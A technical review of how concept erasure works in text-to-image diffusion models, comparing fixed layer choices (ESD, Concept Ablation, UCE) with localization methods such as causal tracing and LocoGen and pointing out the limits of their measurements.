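# Using causal localization to choose which layers of a diffusion model to edit when erasing a concept

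## How text-to-image models are built and how concepts are erased from them

A text-to-image diffusion model turns a written description into a picture. Stable Diffusion, released in 2022, is the one whose internals researchers have studied most, because anyone can download its weights. It was trained on billions of captioned pictures from the web and learned, among other things, the styles of living painters, trademarked characters, the faces of real people and nudity. Concept erasure changes a trained model so that it stops producing a chosen style, object or person.

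To erase a concept by editing a model, researchers have to decide which layers to change. Some first run an experiment to find the layers that control the concept, called localization, and then edit only those. Others edit the same layers for every concept. Most of the early experiments with both approaches date from 2023 and 2024 and used Stable Diffusion 1.x, 2.x and XL, so this section starts with Stable Diffusion's architecture.

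### From prompt to picture

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little of it at a time until a picture is left. Doing this on every pixel takes a lot of computation. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), the paper behind Stable Diffusion, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues therefore first trained an autoencoder, a pair of networks. One network compresses a picture into a small grid of numbers (the latent), and the other expands the grid back into a picture. All the denoising happens on the grid. In their text-to-image model, the grid has an eighth of the picture's height and width, with four numbers at each position.

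The text encoder splits a prompt such as "a house in the style of Van Gogh" into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. Stable Diffusion 1.x uses the text encoder from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. This encoder has 12 blocks (Basu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023, *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*). Each block has a self-attention layer, which passes information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward layer, which transforms each token's vector separately. Because information never passes backward, the vector for "house" contains nothing about the painter. The vector for "Van" can reflect only the first part of his name, while the vectors for "Gogh" and for the end marker and padding that follow can reflect all of it.

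The denoiser then starts from a latent of pure noise. At each step (50 steps is common), it takes in the current latent, the step number and the prompt vectors, and predicts the noise in the latent. The sampler uses that prediction to compute a slightly cleaner latent. After the last step, the decoder expands the final latent into a picture of a house with swirling brushwork.

One more device strengthens the effect of the prompt. Under classifier-free guidance the denoiser runs twice at every step, once with the prompt and once without it, and the sampler combines the two predictions:

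$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon(z_t, t) + \alpha\,[\epsilon(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon(z_t, t)]$$

Here $z_t$ is the latent at step $t$, $c$ stands for the prompt vectors and $\alpha$ is the guidance scale. The bracket holds whatever the prompt adds to the prediction, and a scale above 1 exaggerates it. A typical value is 7.5. (Basu and colleagues write the formula with the prompted prediction in first place, so their scale comes out one lower for the same picture.)

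### Inside the U-Net

Stable Diffusion's denoiser is a U-Net. Its down blocks shrink the grid in stages, a middle block processes the coarsest grid, and the up blocks restore it to full size. Basu and colleagues divide the U-Net they studied into 70 layers across these blocks.

The layers are of four kinds. Residual layers use convolutions to compute an update for each position from its neighbourhood, and add it to what was already there. Feed-forward layers transform each position separately, as in the text encoder. The other two kinds are attention layers. Each position that collects information has a query vector, and each item it can draw on has a key vector and a value vector. The layer compares each query with all the keys, converts the matches into weights that add up to one, and returns the weighted sum of the values.

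In self-attention all three sets come from the image, so that one part of the picture can draw on any other part. Earlier work, which *Consolidating Attention Features for Multi-view Image Editing* (2024) sums up, ties the queries of these layers to the structure of the picture and the keys and values to its appearance. In cross-attention the queries still come from the image, but the keys and values come from the prompt:

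$$Q = W_Q\,\varphi(z_t), \quad K = W_K\,\tau(y), \quad V = W_V\,\tau(y), \quad \text{output} = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The term $\varphi(z_t)$ is the U-Net's current representation of the image, $\tau(y)$ is the text encoder's output for the prompt $y$, $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and the three $W$ matrices are learned weights. If a patch of sky in the half-finished image yields a query close to the key of "Gogh", the value of "Gogh" feeds into that patch and pushes it towards thick swirls. A word's key therefore determines where in the image the word acts, and its value determines what it contributes there. *ConceptSplit* (2025) found that changing the keys when teaching a model new concepts produced noisy, disrupted attention maps, so it trained only the values.

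As *PIU* (2026), a paper on erasing individual people, points out, the prompt influences the latent only through these key and value projections. They are the door by which Van Gogh's name gets into the image. It is a door with many copies, though. Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024), in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, note that every cross-attention layer normally receives the same prompt vectors and applies its own key and value matrices to them. Stable Diffusion XL has 70 cross-attention layers. (That this equals the count of all layers in the older U-Net is a coincidence.)

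A model may store its knowledge of what a Van Gogh looks like in different layers from those where the name enters. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) compared two similar pictures of cars, only one of which came from a prompt containing the word "car". The cross-attention layer it examined contributed to the car when the word was in the prompt, while the self-attention layer contributed either way. Some of the model's knowledge about cars is therefore evidently stored in layers that don't receive the prompt directly.

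Many newer generators replace the U-Net with a diffusion transformer, a denoiser built from a stack of transformer blocks, as in PixArt and FLUX. The stack has no down, middle and up blocks, so layers are identified only by number. PixArt keeps separate cross-attention layers for the text. FLUX puts text tokens and image patches into one sequence and runs attention over both, so the text vectors change from block to block. Editing the cross-attention keys and values has no exact equivalent in FLUX.

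### What an erasure has to achieve

*Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines erasure by two conditions. The edited model must no longer produce images of the erased concepts when prompted for them, and it must still produce the right images for all other prompts, which is called retention. Erasure here means changing the model's weights. Methods that only intervene during image generation, for instance by steering the guidance, leave the weights unchanged, so a user who has the model can switch them off.

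It is hard to erase a concept completely without damaging others. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues made ten edited models, each with one object class erased, and tested their output with an image classifier. On average, accuracy fell from 78.2% to 12.6% on the erased class and from 78.2% to 63.2% on the nine classes meant to be preserved. Erasing the French horn cut accuracy on that class from 99.6% to 0.4%, but also cut accuracy on the other classes from 75.8% to 49.4%. Churches were mostly not erased, as the edited model left out the crosses but still drew the buildings. Tu and colleagues show a different kind of damage from erasing many related concepts: as more celebrities are erased, Stable Diffusion gets worse at drawing a person at all.

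Most studies measure both aims with the CLIP score. CLIP turns an image and a text into one vector each, and the score is the similarity of the two vectors. After erasure, the score should be low between new images and the name of the erased concept, and high between other images and their captions. The usable range is narrow. For example, when Basu and colleagues edited a model to depict Joe Biden instead of Donald Trump as president of the United States, the score for the old caption fell from 0.28 to 0.23 and the score for the new one rose from 0.22 to 0.29.

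Absolute scores are also hard to compare between papers. For unedited Stable Diffusion on captions from COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues report 0.1592. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, report 31.32, which is about twice as high even after dividing by 100. In the first paper, the real photographs scored 0.1561, slightly below the generated images, so a higher score does not guarantee a more faithful image.

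The score has a worse weakness as a test of removal. A low score shows that images from the tested prompts no longer match the tested words, but this can happen because the edit damaged the whole model or because the concept survives under other prompts. When Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues had erased 1,000 artists from one model, its score on ordinary captions had fallen to 16.79. Almost any concept would look erased in a model that badly damaged. Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023), in *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, removed Van Gogh but could still generate his picture with the prompt "starry night painting".

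When used to measure retention, the score does not always reflect real changes to the images. With 50 artists erased, it was 31.22, almost the same as its original value, but LPIPS, which measures how different two images look, had risen from 0.05 with one artist erased to 0.22. The images still matched their captions, but their appearance had changed.

Human judges are a useful but imprecise check. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues asked 13 people to rate from 1 to 5 how sure they were that an image was by a given artist. Images from the edited model averaged 1.12, images from the unedited model 3.21, and genuine works by the artist only 3.85.

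### The usual fixed choices

A fixed choice is a set of layers that a method edits for every concept, with no localization step. Three erasure methods from 2023 established this practice, and all three mainly targeted cross-attention.

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues called their method ESD, for Erased Stable Diffusion. It keeps a frozen copy of the original model, with weights $\theta^*$, and trains a second copy, $\theta$, to predict the following when the prompt names the unwanted concept $c$:

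$$\epsilon_{\theta}(z_t, c, t) \leftarrow \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, t) - \eta\,[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, t)]$$

This is the guidance formula with the sign of the bracket reversed, so that the name "Van Gogh" now steers the picture away from Van Gogh. The strength $\eta$ is usually 1. Training takes 1,000 steps and needs no pictures, only the name. The method comes in two versions. ESD-x trains the cross-attention layers, and ESD-u trains everything in the U-Net except those. (Later papers sometimes describe ESD-u wrongly, as training all parameters or even as training only cross-attention.)

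The split follows from the car experiment. When ESD's developers used ESD-x to erase Van Gogh, his style disappeared from images whose prompts named him, and other painters' styles were nearly unaffected. ESD-u also removed traces of his style from images in the other painters' styles. The developers wanted this wider effect for nudity, because prompts that lead to nude images often do not mention it. On a set of sexual prompts, a classifier flagged 35% of the original model's images as inappropriate. At a strength of 3, ESD-x reduced this to 23% and ESD-u to 12%.

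Kumari and colleagues' method, Concept Ablation, replaces the unwanted concept with a broader one, called the anchor. For example, the edited model learns to predict the same noise for "Grumpy Cat" as for "cat". They tried training three sets of weights: the cross-attention keys and values, the text embedding inside the text encoder, and the whole U-Net. None was best in every test. Training only the text embedding removed objects at least as well as training cross-attention and damaged related concepts slightly less, but a small spelling mistake in the prompt could bring the object back. Training the whole U-Net worked best against memorized images (near-copies of training pictures), reducing their average rate across eight prompts from 60.1% to 0.3%.

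The third method is Unified Concept Editing, or UCE, by Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues. It changes the key and value matrices of all cross-attention layers with a closed-form edit, which computes the new weights directly instead of training them. The edit maps an artist's name to the output for a neutral word such as "art" and preserves the outputs for a list of other concepts. The edit takes less than a minute.

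The text encoder is the other common target. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) sorts the fine-tuning methods by whether they alter the denoiser or the CLIP text encoder. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) reports that AdvUn, a descendant of ESD, was tested on layers in both components and resisted adversarial prompts best when the erasure was done in the text encoder.

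It is hard to say how much the choice of layers contributes to these results. *Safeguard Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Human Feedback Inversion* (2024) disputes the case for using ESD-u to erase nudity. Its method, SDD, trained only the cross-attention layers and still left much less nudity than ESD-x. The paper suggests that reversed guidance, rather than the restriction to cross-attention, may have limited ESD-x. If so, a comparison of two sets of layers under one training objective may not hold under another, which is a reason to treat all such comparisons in this field with caution.

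Cross-attention is still the default place to edit. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (October 2026) uses ESD-x, Concept Ablation and UCE as baselines, all three applied to cross-attention weights, and *Empty SPACE* (2026) introduces a new closed-form method for the same weights. It is less clear how well the older methods work on newer models. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025) calls ESD incompatible with Stable Diffusion 3, which uses flow matching, a different way of scheduling the path from noise to image. Yet *FlowErase-RL* (2026), which studies erasure in flow-matching models, includes ESD among its baselines.

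Localization is appealing because these fixed sets contain so many layers. If only a few of Stable Diffusion XL's 70 cross-attention layers control a painter's style, editing all 70 changes many weights unnecessarily, and each unnecessary change could damage concepts the model should retain. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) uses both approaches as baselines, with UCE editing a fixed set and LocoEdit applying a closed-form edit only to the layers a localization method selects. Does locating a concept first lead to a better choice of layers than using a fixed set? If it doesn't, why not, given that the located layers are supposed to control the concept?

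## Restoring clean activations one layer at a time

In 2023, Basu and colleagues looked for the layers of Stable Diffusion 1.4 that control a style, an object, a colour or an action. They adapted causal tracing, which other researchers had used to find where language models store facts. They damaged the prompt so that the concept disappeared from the picture, then restored the activations from the undamaged prompt at a single layer and checked whether the concept came back.

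The method is a form of causal mediation analysis, which studies how changing a cause alters an outcome through intermediate variables. Here the cause is the artist's name in the prompt, the outcome is the generated image, and the intermediate variables are the activations, the numbers each layer passes to later layers.

### Three runs of one caption

In the clean run, the model generates an image as usual from a caption such as "airplane in the style of Van Gogh", and the experimenter stores the output of every layer at every denoising step.

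Before a caption enters the first block of the text encoder, each token is represented by a word embedding, a fixed vector that doesn't depend on the neighbouring words. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random Gaussian noise to the embeddings of "Van" and "Gogh" and leaves the other words alone. The resulting picture no longer follows that part of the caption.

The restored run repeats the corrupted run with one exception. At one layer, $a_i$, the experimenter overwrites the activation with the one stored from the clean run:

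$$a_i^{\text{corrupted}}(t) \leftarrow a_i^{\text{clean}}(t) \quad \text{at every denoising step } t$$

All the other layers compute their outputs from their inputs, so the layers after $a_i$ receive a mixture of clean and corrupted input. The sampler then applies classifier-free guidance as usual. If Van Gogh's brushwork returns, $a_i$ counts as causal for style. The experimenter repeats this test for each of the U-Net's 70 layers.

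Basu and colleagues don't report how strong the noise was. This could matter because weak noise would leave part of the name readable, while very strong noise could push the text encoder into states that no real caption produces.

### The captions and the score

They ran this test on a set of probe captions that they built from templates:

| Attribute | Template | Built from | Captions |
|---|---|---|---|
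| Object | A photo of *object* in *location* | 24 objects, 7 locations | 168 |
| Style | A *object* in the style of *style* | 80 objects, 7 styles | 560 |
| Colour | A *colour* *object* | 80 objects, 7 colours | 560 |
| Action | An *animal* *action* | 14 animals, 4 actions | 56 |

The list of 24 objects contains "tv" twice, so there are 161 different object captions. They also wrote 96 captions about viewpoint and 96 about the number of objects, but didn't focus on them because the unedited model often gets these wrong, and causal tracing needs a clean picture that shows the concept.

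The seven styles are baroque and those of Monet, Picasso, Dalí, Van Gogh, Leonardo da Vinci and Michelangelo. The researchers pooled the results by attribute, which gives one set of layers for style in general. The pooled results don't show whether Van Gogh and Monet depend on different layers, which someone erasing only one of them would want to know. The probe set also contains no trademarked characters or portraits of real people, although both are common targets of erasure.

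Restoring each of the 70 layers for each of the 1,344 captions produces 94,080 pictures, far too many for people to judge. The researchers therefore used the CLIP score. The quantity they wanted is the indirect effect of a layer, the amount by which restoring it improves the match between picture and caption:

$$\text{IE}(a_i) = \text{CLIPScore}\big(x^{\text{restored}}(a_i),\, c\big) - \text{CLIPScore}\big(x^{\text{corrupted}},\, c\big)$$

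Here $x^{\text{restored}}(a_i)$ is the picture after restoring layer $a_i$, $x^{\text{corrupted}}$ is the picture from the corrupted run, and $c$ is the original caption. For a given caption, the corrupted picture is the same whichever layer the experimenter restores, so the second term lowers every layer's result by the same amount and can't change their order. The researchers therefore dropped it and used the restored picture's CLIP score alone.

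This shortcut works for the formula above, which comes from the version that Basu and colleagues published in 2024 at ICLR, a machine learning conference. The preprint uses the absolute value of the difference instead. There, a layer would appear to have a large effect if restoring it made the picture match its caption even less than the corrupted picture did, so dropping the second term could change the order of the layers.

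A score without the baseline doesn't show how much of the match was there before the experimenter restored any activations. For instance, a picture of a kitchen without a vase already matches part of the caption "a photo of a vase in the kitchen".

Basu and colleagues used human ratings to set the threshold for counting a layer as causal, because they observed that restored pictures that follow the caption have only slightly higher CLIP scores than those that don't. For 10 captions per attribute, people marked each restored picture as faithful to the caption or not. The researchers kept the layers that passed on all 10 captions and averaged each layer's CLIP score over those captions. They then used the lowest average as that attribute's threshold for the whole probe set.

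The differences between good and bad pictures are so small that a different set of 10 captions could move the threshold and change how many layers pass. The number of causal layers is therefore less certain than the results for the individual layers that the researchers also illustrate with pictures.

### Results for the U-Net

Basu and colleagues found causal layers across the U-Net, in the down, middle and up blocks, most densely in the up blocks. (The up blocks also have the most layers, 39 of the 70, against 26 in the down blocks and five in the middle.) This spread differs from the results in language models, where a few neighbouring layers stood out.

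Which layers are causal depends on the attribute. Restoring the first self-attention layer brought back a style, but not an object, a colour or an action. The cross-attention layer in the middle block was causal only for actions, such as a dog running. Restoring a feed-forward layer in the second down block brought back colours, and restoring a residual layer in the same block brought back objects. However, Basu's slides about this work, *Interpretable Generative AI*, list that residual layer as causal for all the attributes.

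Restoring the cross-attention layers mostly had little effect, which surprised the researchers because these are the only layers of the U-Net that receive the prompt. When they restored the first one, for example, the pictures still lacked the main object. They concluded that a significant amount of the model's knowledge is in the residual and self-attention layers.

That seems inconsistent with the 2023 methods that fixed their choice of layers in advance and removed artists' styles by editing only cross-attention. The design of the test probably explains the discrepancy. The U-Net in the test has 16 cross-attention layers, and when one is restored, the other 15 still receive a garbled name. Each layer can therefore score low on its own even if all 16 have a large effect together, and editing all 16 uses that joint effect.

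A layer with a high score also may not store the concept. The first self-attention layer comes before the first cross-attention layer, so at any given step it has not yet received anything from the prompt. If the clean and corrupted runs start from the same noise, this layer's activations are identical in both runs at the first step. They differ later only because earlier steps have made the clean run's latent look a little like a Van Gogh. Copying the activations at every step passes the look of the clean picture to the corrupted run as it develops, so the layer may score highly because it transmits the style, even if it contains no knowledge of it.

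The same goes for layers close to the end of the U-Net. In the extreme case, an experimenter who copied the U-Net's final output at every step would get the clean picture back exactly but learn nothing about where the style comes from. The later a layer is, the fewer corrupted computations follow it. This may partly explain why the causal layers are denser in the up blocks. Residual layers may have a similar advantage. They add their update to their input, so an activation copied after that addition also includes what earlier layers contributed.

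In a further experiment, Basu and colleagues restored the residual layer that is causal for objects and replaced the entire caption with Gaussian noise in every cross-attention layer after it. The object still appeared in the pictures they show, but not when they restored randomly chosen non-causal layers instead. They inferred that the activations of certain layers act as signatures of a visual attribute and can bypass the prompt. The experiment shows that these activations contain enough information to draw the object, but it can't show whether the layer itself supplied this information or received it from earlier layers.

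### Results for the text encoder

In the text encoder, the researchers restored one layer at one token, which they call a state, rather than a whole layer as in the U-Net. For all four attributes, the only causal state in the encoder's 24 layers was the output of the first self-attention layer at the last token of the subject. In "airplane in the style of Van Gogh", this is the token "Gogh".

In Basu's slides, the effect depends on both the layer and the token. For the caption "photo of a bottle in a room", restoring the first self-attention layer at "bottle" made the bottle reappear. Restoring that layer at any other token shown, including "room", did not, and neither did restoring the ninth self-attention layer at any token shown.

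The researchers had not expected the causal layer to be the first attention layer, because in language models the causal layers were feed-forward layers in the middle of the network. A single layer is much easier to edit than layers scattered across a U-Net, and they went on to build DiffQuickFix, a closed-form edit for that layer.

The contrast between the two networks depends partly on how much the experimenter restores. Each block of the text encoder passes its result only to the next block. If the experimenter restored the full state of every token after any one block, all later blocks would compute the same results as in the clean run and the U-Net would receive a clean prompt, so every block would pass the test. The encoder's knowledge appears localized only when the experimenter restores a single token, and the U-Net results come from a different kind of intervention.

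### Does noise at the input favour the first layer?

The only causal state is also the earliest one that the researchers could restore after adding the noise, so the method may favour the first layer no matter where the model stores its knowledge.

The structure of the encoder gives some reason to think that early repairs have an advantage simply because they are early. The tokens after "bottle", including the end marker and the padding, take in information about the bottle in each of the 12 self-attention layers, and the U-Net receives the vectors of all these tokens. If the experimenter repairs "bottle" in the first layer, the later tokens have 11 more attention layers in which to pick up the clean version. If the repair comes in the last layer, the vector for "bottle" is clean, but the later tokens have already absorbed the noisy version.

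Two findings suggest that timing isn't the whole explanation. Causal tracing in language models also starts with noise at the input, yet it identified layers in the middle. The comparison is imperfect because a language model predicts the next word from the last token's vector alone, while the U-Net uses every token's vector. And if only timing mattered, the effect should fade gradually from layer to layer, but Basu and colleagues report a single causal state. Even the feed-forward layer right after it didn't qualify. A threshold can make a gradual decline look sharp, though, which weakens this evidence.

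A direct test would be to add the noise halfway through the encoder. If the causal state moved to the layer just after the noise, causal tracing would be measuring each layer's distance from the noise. Basu and colleagues did not run this test, so the question remains open for the CLIP encoder.

In *Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models*, Staniszewski, Cywiński and colleagues (2025) used a second ordinary prompt instead of noise. They studied only the words that appear inside a picture, such as the lettering on a sign. In Stable Diffusion 3, a diffusion transformer, they first ran the model on a prompt with one word on the sign and stored the keys and values that each attention layer computed from the prompt. Then they ran it on a prompt with a different word and overwrote the keys and values of one layer at a time with the stored ones.

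Of the 24 layers, only layer 10 responded strongly. It is well inside the stack, so copying activations doesn't always identify the first layer. However, lettering in a diffusion transformer is very different from painting styles in a CLIP encoder, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of noise in the earlier study.

Layer 10 also did not fully control the lettering. Staniszewski and colleagues used text-recognition software to read the letters in the pictures, then scored how closely they matched the letters of each word, with 1 being a perfect match. The intervention removed the original word more effectively than it produced the new one. The score for the original word fell from 0.544 to 0.266, while the score for the new word rose only from 0.231 to 0.333.

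### The retest on newer models

How far the results carry over depends on the model. Basu and colleagues found the same single state in Stable Diffusion 2.1, which has a larger CLIP text encoder than version 1.4. In their example pictures, the concept returned when they restored the first self-attention layer at the last subject token, but not when they restored the fourth or the tenth.

In 2024, Basu and colleagues repeated the tracing on two newer generators, Stable Diffusion XL and DeepFloyd IF. No single state of the text encoder brought the concept back in either model. They described the causal states in the U-Net as distributed and concluded that causal tracing "fails in pinpointing localized knowledge" in these models.

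For DeepFloyd, the text encoder offers a plausible reason. It uses T5, a language model in which information passes between tokens in both directions, whereas in CLIP it passes only forward, a contrast Basu and colleagues also point out. In T5, "Van" and all the words before the name can take in information from "Gogh". No token has the special position that "Gogh" has in CLIP, and the noise reaches every token in the first layer, so restoring one token achieves less.

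This can't explain the result for Stable Diffusion XL, whose two text encoders are both CLIP models. Having two encoders may be part of the reason, because when a state is restored in only one, the other still passes a corrupted version of the name to the U-Net.

The tracing was meant to find a good place to edit, but the text encoder no longer had one. Basu gives this and the scattering of causal states across the U-Net as reasons for developing a new method.

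A small set of layers may control a concept even if a trace fails to find them. Staniszewski and colleagues changed the lettering in a picture by giving a different prompt to just one of DeepFloyd's 22 cross-attention layers. The older method of restoring clean activations may have missed such layers because it restores each one while the rest of the network is still corrupted.

### Bringing a concept back and taking it away

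A layer that passes the test is sufficient to bring the concept back when its activations are clean, even though the name in the prompt is garbled and every other layer is left to work with the damage. In erasure, the prompt is intact and the other layers work normally. Editing one layer then removes the concept only if the model needs that layer to produce it, and restoring activations doesn't test that.

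Basu and colleagues observed that a concept can have more than one sufficient layer, each able to restore the picture on its own. If two layers can each restore Van Gogh's style, changing only one may have little effect, because the other can still supply it.

The text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.x is a more favourable case because the whole prompt passes through it before any of it reaches the U-Net. An edit there can therefore alter what all 16 cross-attention layers receive. This helps explain why the researchers could turn their finding about the encoder into an editing method but did not attempt the same with the U-Net's causal layers. To find out which parts of the U-Net are needed to generate a concept, an experimenter has to start from an intact run, interfere with a few layers and see whether the concept disappears.

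## Giving a few layers a different prompt

In 2024, Basu and colleagues introduced LocoGen, a test of this kind. The model generates a picture from a prompt such as "a house in the style of Van Gogh", but a few cross-attention layers receive "a painting" instead. If Van Gogh's style disappears even though all the other layers still receive his name, those few layers control the style.

Swapping prompts this way is easy in a U-Net because an experimenter can give any cross-attention layer different prompt vectors without changing any weights.

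### How the search works

The experimenter starts with $N$ pairs of prompts. In each pair, $T_i$ contains the attribute and $T'_i$ omits or replaces it. For style, the replacement is "a painting". For objects, "R2-D2" becomes "robot", "Snoopy" becomes "dog", "Nemo" becomes "fish" and "cat" becomes "dog". Basu and colleagues also tested "facts", meaning who holds an office. "The President of the United States" becomes "Joe Biden", and "the British Monarch" becomes "Prince Charles".

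The text encoder turns the two prompts into vectors $c_i$ and $c'_i$. The experimenter then picks a window of $m$ adjacent cross-attention layers, starting at layer $j$. Layers inside the window compute their keys and values from the second prompt, and all the others use the first:

$$K_l = W_K^{l}\,u_l, \quad V_l = W_V^{l}\,u_l, \qquad u_l = \begin{cases} c'_i & \text{if } j \le l < j+m \\ c_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

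For each position of the window, the model generates a picture $x_i(j)$ for every pair, and the experimenter averages the CLIP scores between these pictures and the original prompts:

$$S_m(j) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{CLIPScore}\big(x_i(j),\, T_i\big)$$

For styles and objects, the experimenter picks the window with the lowest average score, because a low score suggests that the attribute is gone. For facts, they score the pictures against the replacement prompt and pick the window with the highest average, since the aim is to make Joe Biden appear. They try different window sizes $m$ and keep the smallest one that removes the attribute.

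Sliding a window keeps the search short because a model with $M$ cross-attention layers has only $M - m + 1$ windows of $m$ consecutive layers. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 16 such layers, so there are 15 windows of two layers, compared with 120 ways to choose any two. Stable Diffusion XL has 70, so there are 66 windows of five layers, compared with about 12 million ways to choose any five.

Because LocoGen only tests windows of adjacent layers, it never tests the other 105 pairs in Stable Diffusion 1.5. Suppose layers 3 and 12 can each supply Van Gogh's style without the other. Swapping the prompt in only one of them would change little, and no two-layer window contains both. The smallest window containing both would be ten layers long, and eight of those layers would be unrelated to the style.

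The search also returns a window for any size the experimenter tries, because one of the averages is always the lowest. The experimenter has to judge separately whether that window removes the attribute.

The score can also reward the wrong change, because it compares the picture with the entire original prompt, including the house. The paper's appendix gives the replacement for style as "a painting", which doesn't mention a house, so a window could score well by removing the house and leaving the brushwork. The example on Basu and colleagues' slides, "a painting of a house", avoids this problem by changing only the style.

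### Direct and indirect effects

Basu and colleagues say that LocoGen measures a layer's direct effect on the picture, whereas causal tracing measures an indirect effect. The result of causal tracing depends on how much one clean layer can achieve while the rest of the network receives a damaged prompt. LocoGen gives all layers readable prompts, but a few layers get a different prompt from the rest.

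This helps explain why the two methods give such different impressions of cross-attention. A style may depend on a layer that is too weak to restore that style by itself.

The effect is "direct" only in the sense that the experimenter changes the prompt given to the layers in the window. The layers after the window still transform its output before it affects the picture, and later denoising steps start from a latent that earlier swaps have already changed.

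The two methods also search different parts of the model. LocoGen can only test layers that receive the prompt, so it can't test the U-Net's first self-attention layer, where tracing restored style. Their results do agree for at least one cross-attention layer, the last one in the down blocks. Basu and colleagues used it as an example of a layer that doesn't restore style, and LocoGen doesn't select it for style either.

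LocoGen comes closer to erasure than tracing does, but it still doesn't test an edit. The swap both removes Van Gogh's name and supplies "a painting", so the result may depend on the replacement as well as on the layer. The swap also leaves the model's weights unchanged. To make the change permanent, Basu and colleagues developed LocoEdit, a closed-form edit for the located layers.

### The located layers

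Basu and colleagues applied LocoGen to five models. One of them, Openjourney, is a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion with the same layout as version 1.5.

| Model | Cross-attention layers | Style | Objects | Office-holders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 16 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Openjourney | 16 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 16 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 70 | 45 | 15 | 45 |
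| DeepFloyd IF | 22 | 12 (Van Gogh), 16 (Monet) | 3 | 6 (British monarch), 12 (US president) |

In each of the first four models, the example prompts for Van Gogh and Monet lead to the same layer. If this holds for other painters, an experimenter has to search for the style layer only once per model. In DeepFloyd, the location changes with the prompt, so a search for one painter wouldn't show where to edit for another.

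Openjourney was fine-tuned from Stable Diffusion 1.5, so the match between them is little evidence that the locations are general. The other models differ even in which attributes share a layer. Office-holders share a layer with objects in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and with style in Stable Diffusion XL, but have their own layer in Stable Diffusion 2.1.

The tests on office-holders come closest to covering the identities of real people, but they are an imperfect substitute. The prompt "President of the United States" gives an office, and the model has to supply the person. Erasing a politician requires handling prompts that contain the politician's name, and the layer that links an office to a face may not be the one that responds to the name. The test also counts Biden's appearance as success, which is the opposite of the goal in erasure.

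### Which layer is "layer 8"?

The paper numbers layers in two ways, which makes it easy to pick the wrong one. In the main text and example pictures, each number refers to a whole cross-attention layer, as the released code confirms. For Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, Openjourney and DeepFloyd, the appendix lists number the key and value matrices separately, so the 16 layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5 appear there as 32 entries, numbered from 0 to 31.

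If whole cross-attention layers are numbered from zero, layer 8 of Stable Diffusion 1.5 is `up_blocks.1.attentions.1` in the code. The appendix numbers the key and value matrices separately, so this layer's matrices are entries 16 and 17. Entry 8 is the key matrix of a layer in the down blocks, and using it by mistake would edit the wrong half of the U-Net. Layer 6 is the only cross-attention layer in the middle block, and layer 7 is the first one after it.

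For Stable Diffusion XL, the appendix does number whole layers, from 0 to 69. Layer 45 is in the first up block, in a group of ten cross-attention layers called `up_blocks.0.attentions.1`, and layer 15 is in a group of ten in the down blocks, `down_blocks.2.attentions.1`. (Several captions for these pictures wrongly say Openjourney, which has no layer 45.)

A single number also can't fully describe a window of two or more layers. Anyone repeating the experiment needs both the position and $m$.

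### The human ratings

Basu and colleagues also asked people to compare the original pictures with those from the swapped runs and rate the effect on the attribute from 1 to 5. They report that raters confirmed the effect of the located layers in 92.58% of cases.

That figure counts every rating above 1, whether the change was slight or complete, so it doesn't show how often the swap removed an attribute completely. An artist who wants a style removed would not be satisfied if it were only weakened.

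Giving a model two prompts at once naturally produces partial changes. *Blending Concepts with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) sends different prompts to different cross-attention blocks of a U-Net to merge two concepts in one picture. A rating above 1 could reflect such a mixture. It also doesn't show that the located window is special, since a different prompt in some other window might visibly change the picture too. To show that the window is special, raters would have to judge pictures from windows that the search rejected.

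### Do other prompt experiments find the same layers?

A year before LocoGen, *P+* (Voynov, Chu and colleagues, 2023) gave different prompts to different cross-attention layers of Stable Diffusion 1.4. It divided the layers by the size of the image grid they work on in the U-Net. The six coarse layers, in and around the middle block, work on grids of 8×8 or 16×16 positions, and the ten fine layers work on grids of 32×32 or 64×64. When the coarse layers received "green lizard" and the fine layers received "red cube", the model drew a red lizard.

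For a systematic test, the researchers paired prompts such as "blue car, impressionism" and "red house, graffiti". At first, all 16 layers received the first prompt. The researchers then switched layers to the second prompt in stages, from the middle of the U-Net outwards, and used CLIP to measure which prompt's object, colour and style appeared in the picture. They did this for 64 pairs of prompts, generating eight pictures per pair at each stage.

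Switching the prompt for the coarse layers was enough to change the object, but the colour changed only when the prompt had been switched for all the layers. Style was in between, and Voynov and colleagues concluded that every layer contributes to it.

On objects, this agrees well with LocoGen, which locates them in the middle block of Stable Diffusion 1.5. On style, the agreement is only partial. LocoGen's layer 8 is one of the coarse layers, but a style to which every layer contributes can't be confined to a small window. The difference may come from the task, since LocoGen only has to remove the old style, while in the *P+* experiment a new style has to override a competing style that the remaining layers still receive. Staniszewski and colleagues saw a similar asymmetry with lettering.

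The *P+* results also show where a search limited to adjacent layers would fail. The fine layers, which matter most for colour, are at both ends of the U-Net, four before the coarse layers and six after them. Any window that contains both groups also includes all the coarse layers, so LocoGen could not isolate the full set of fine layers.

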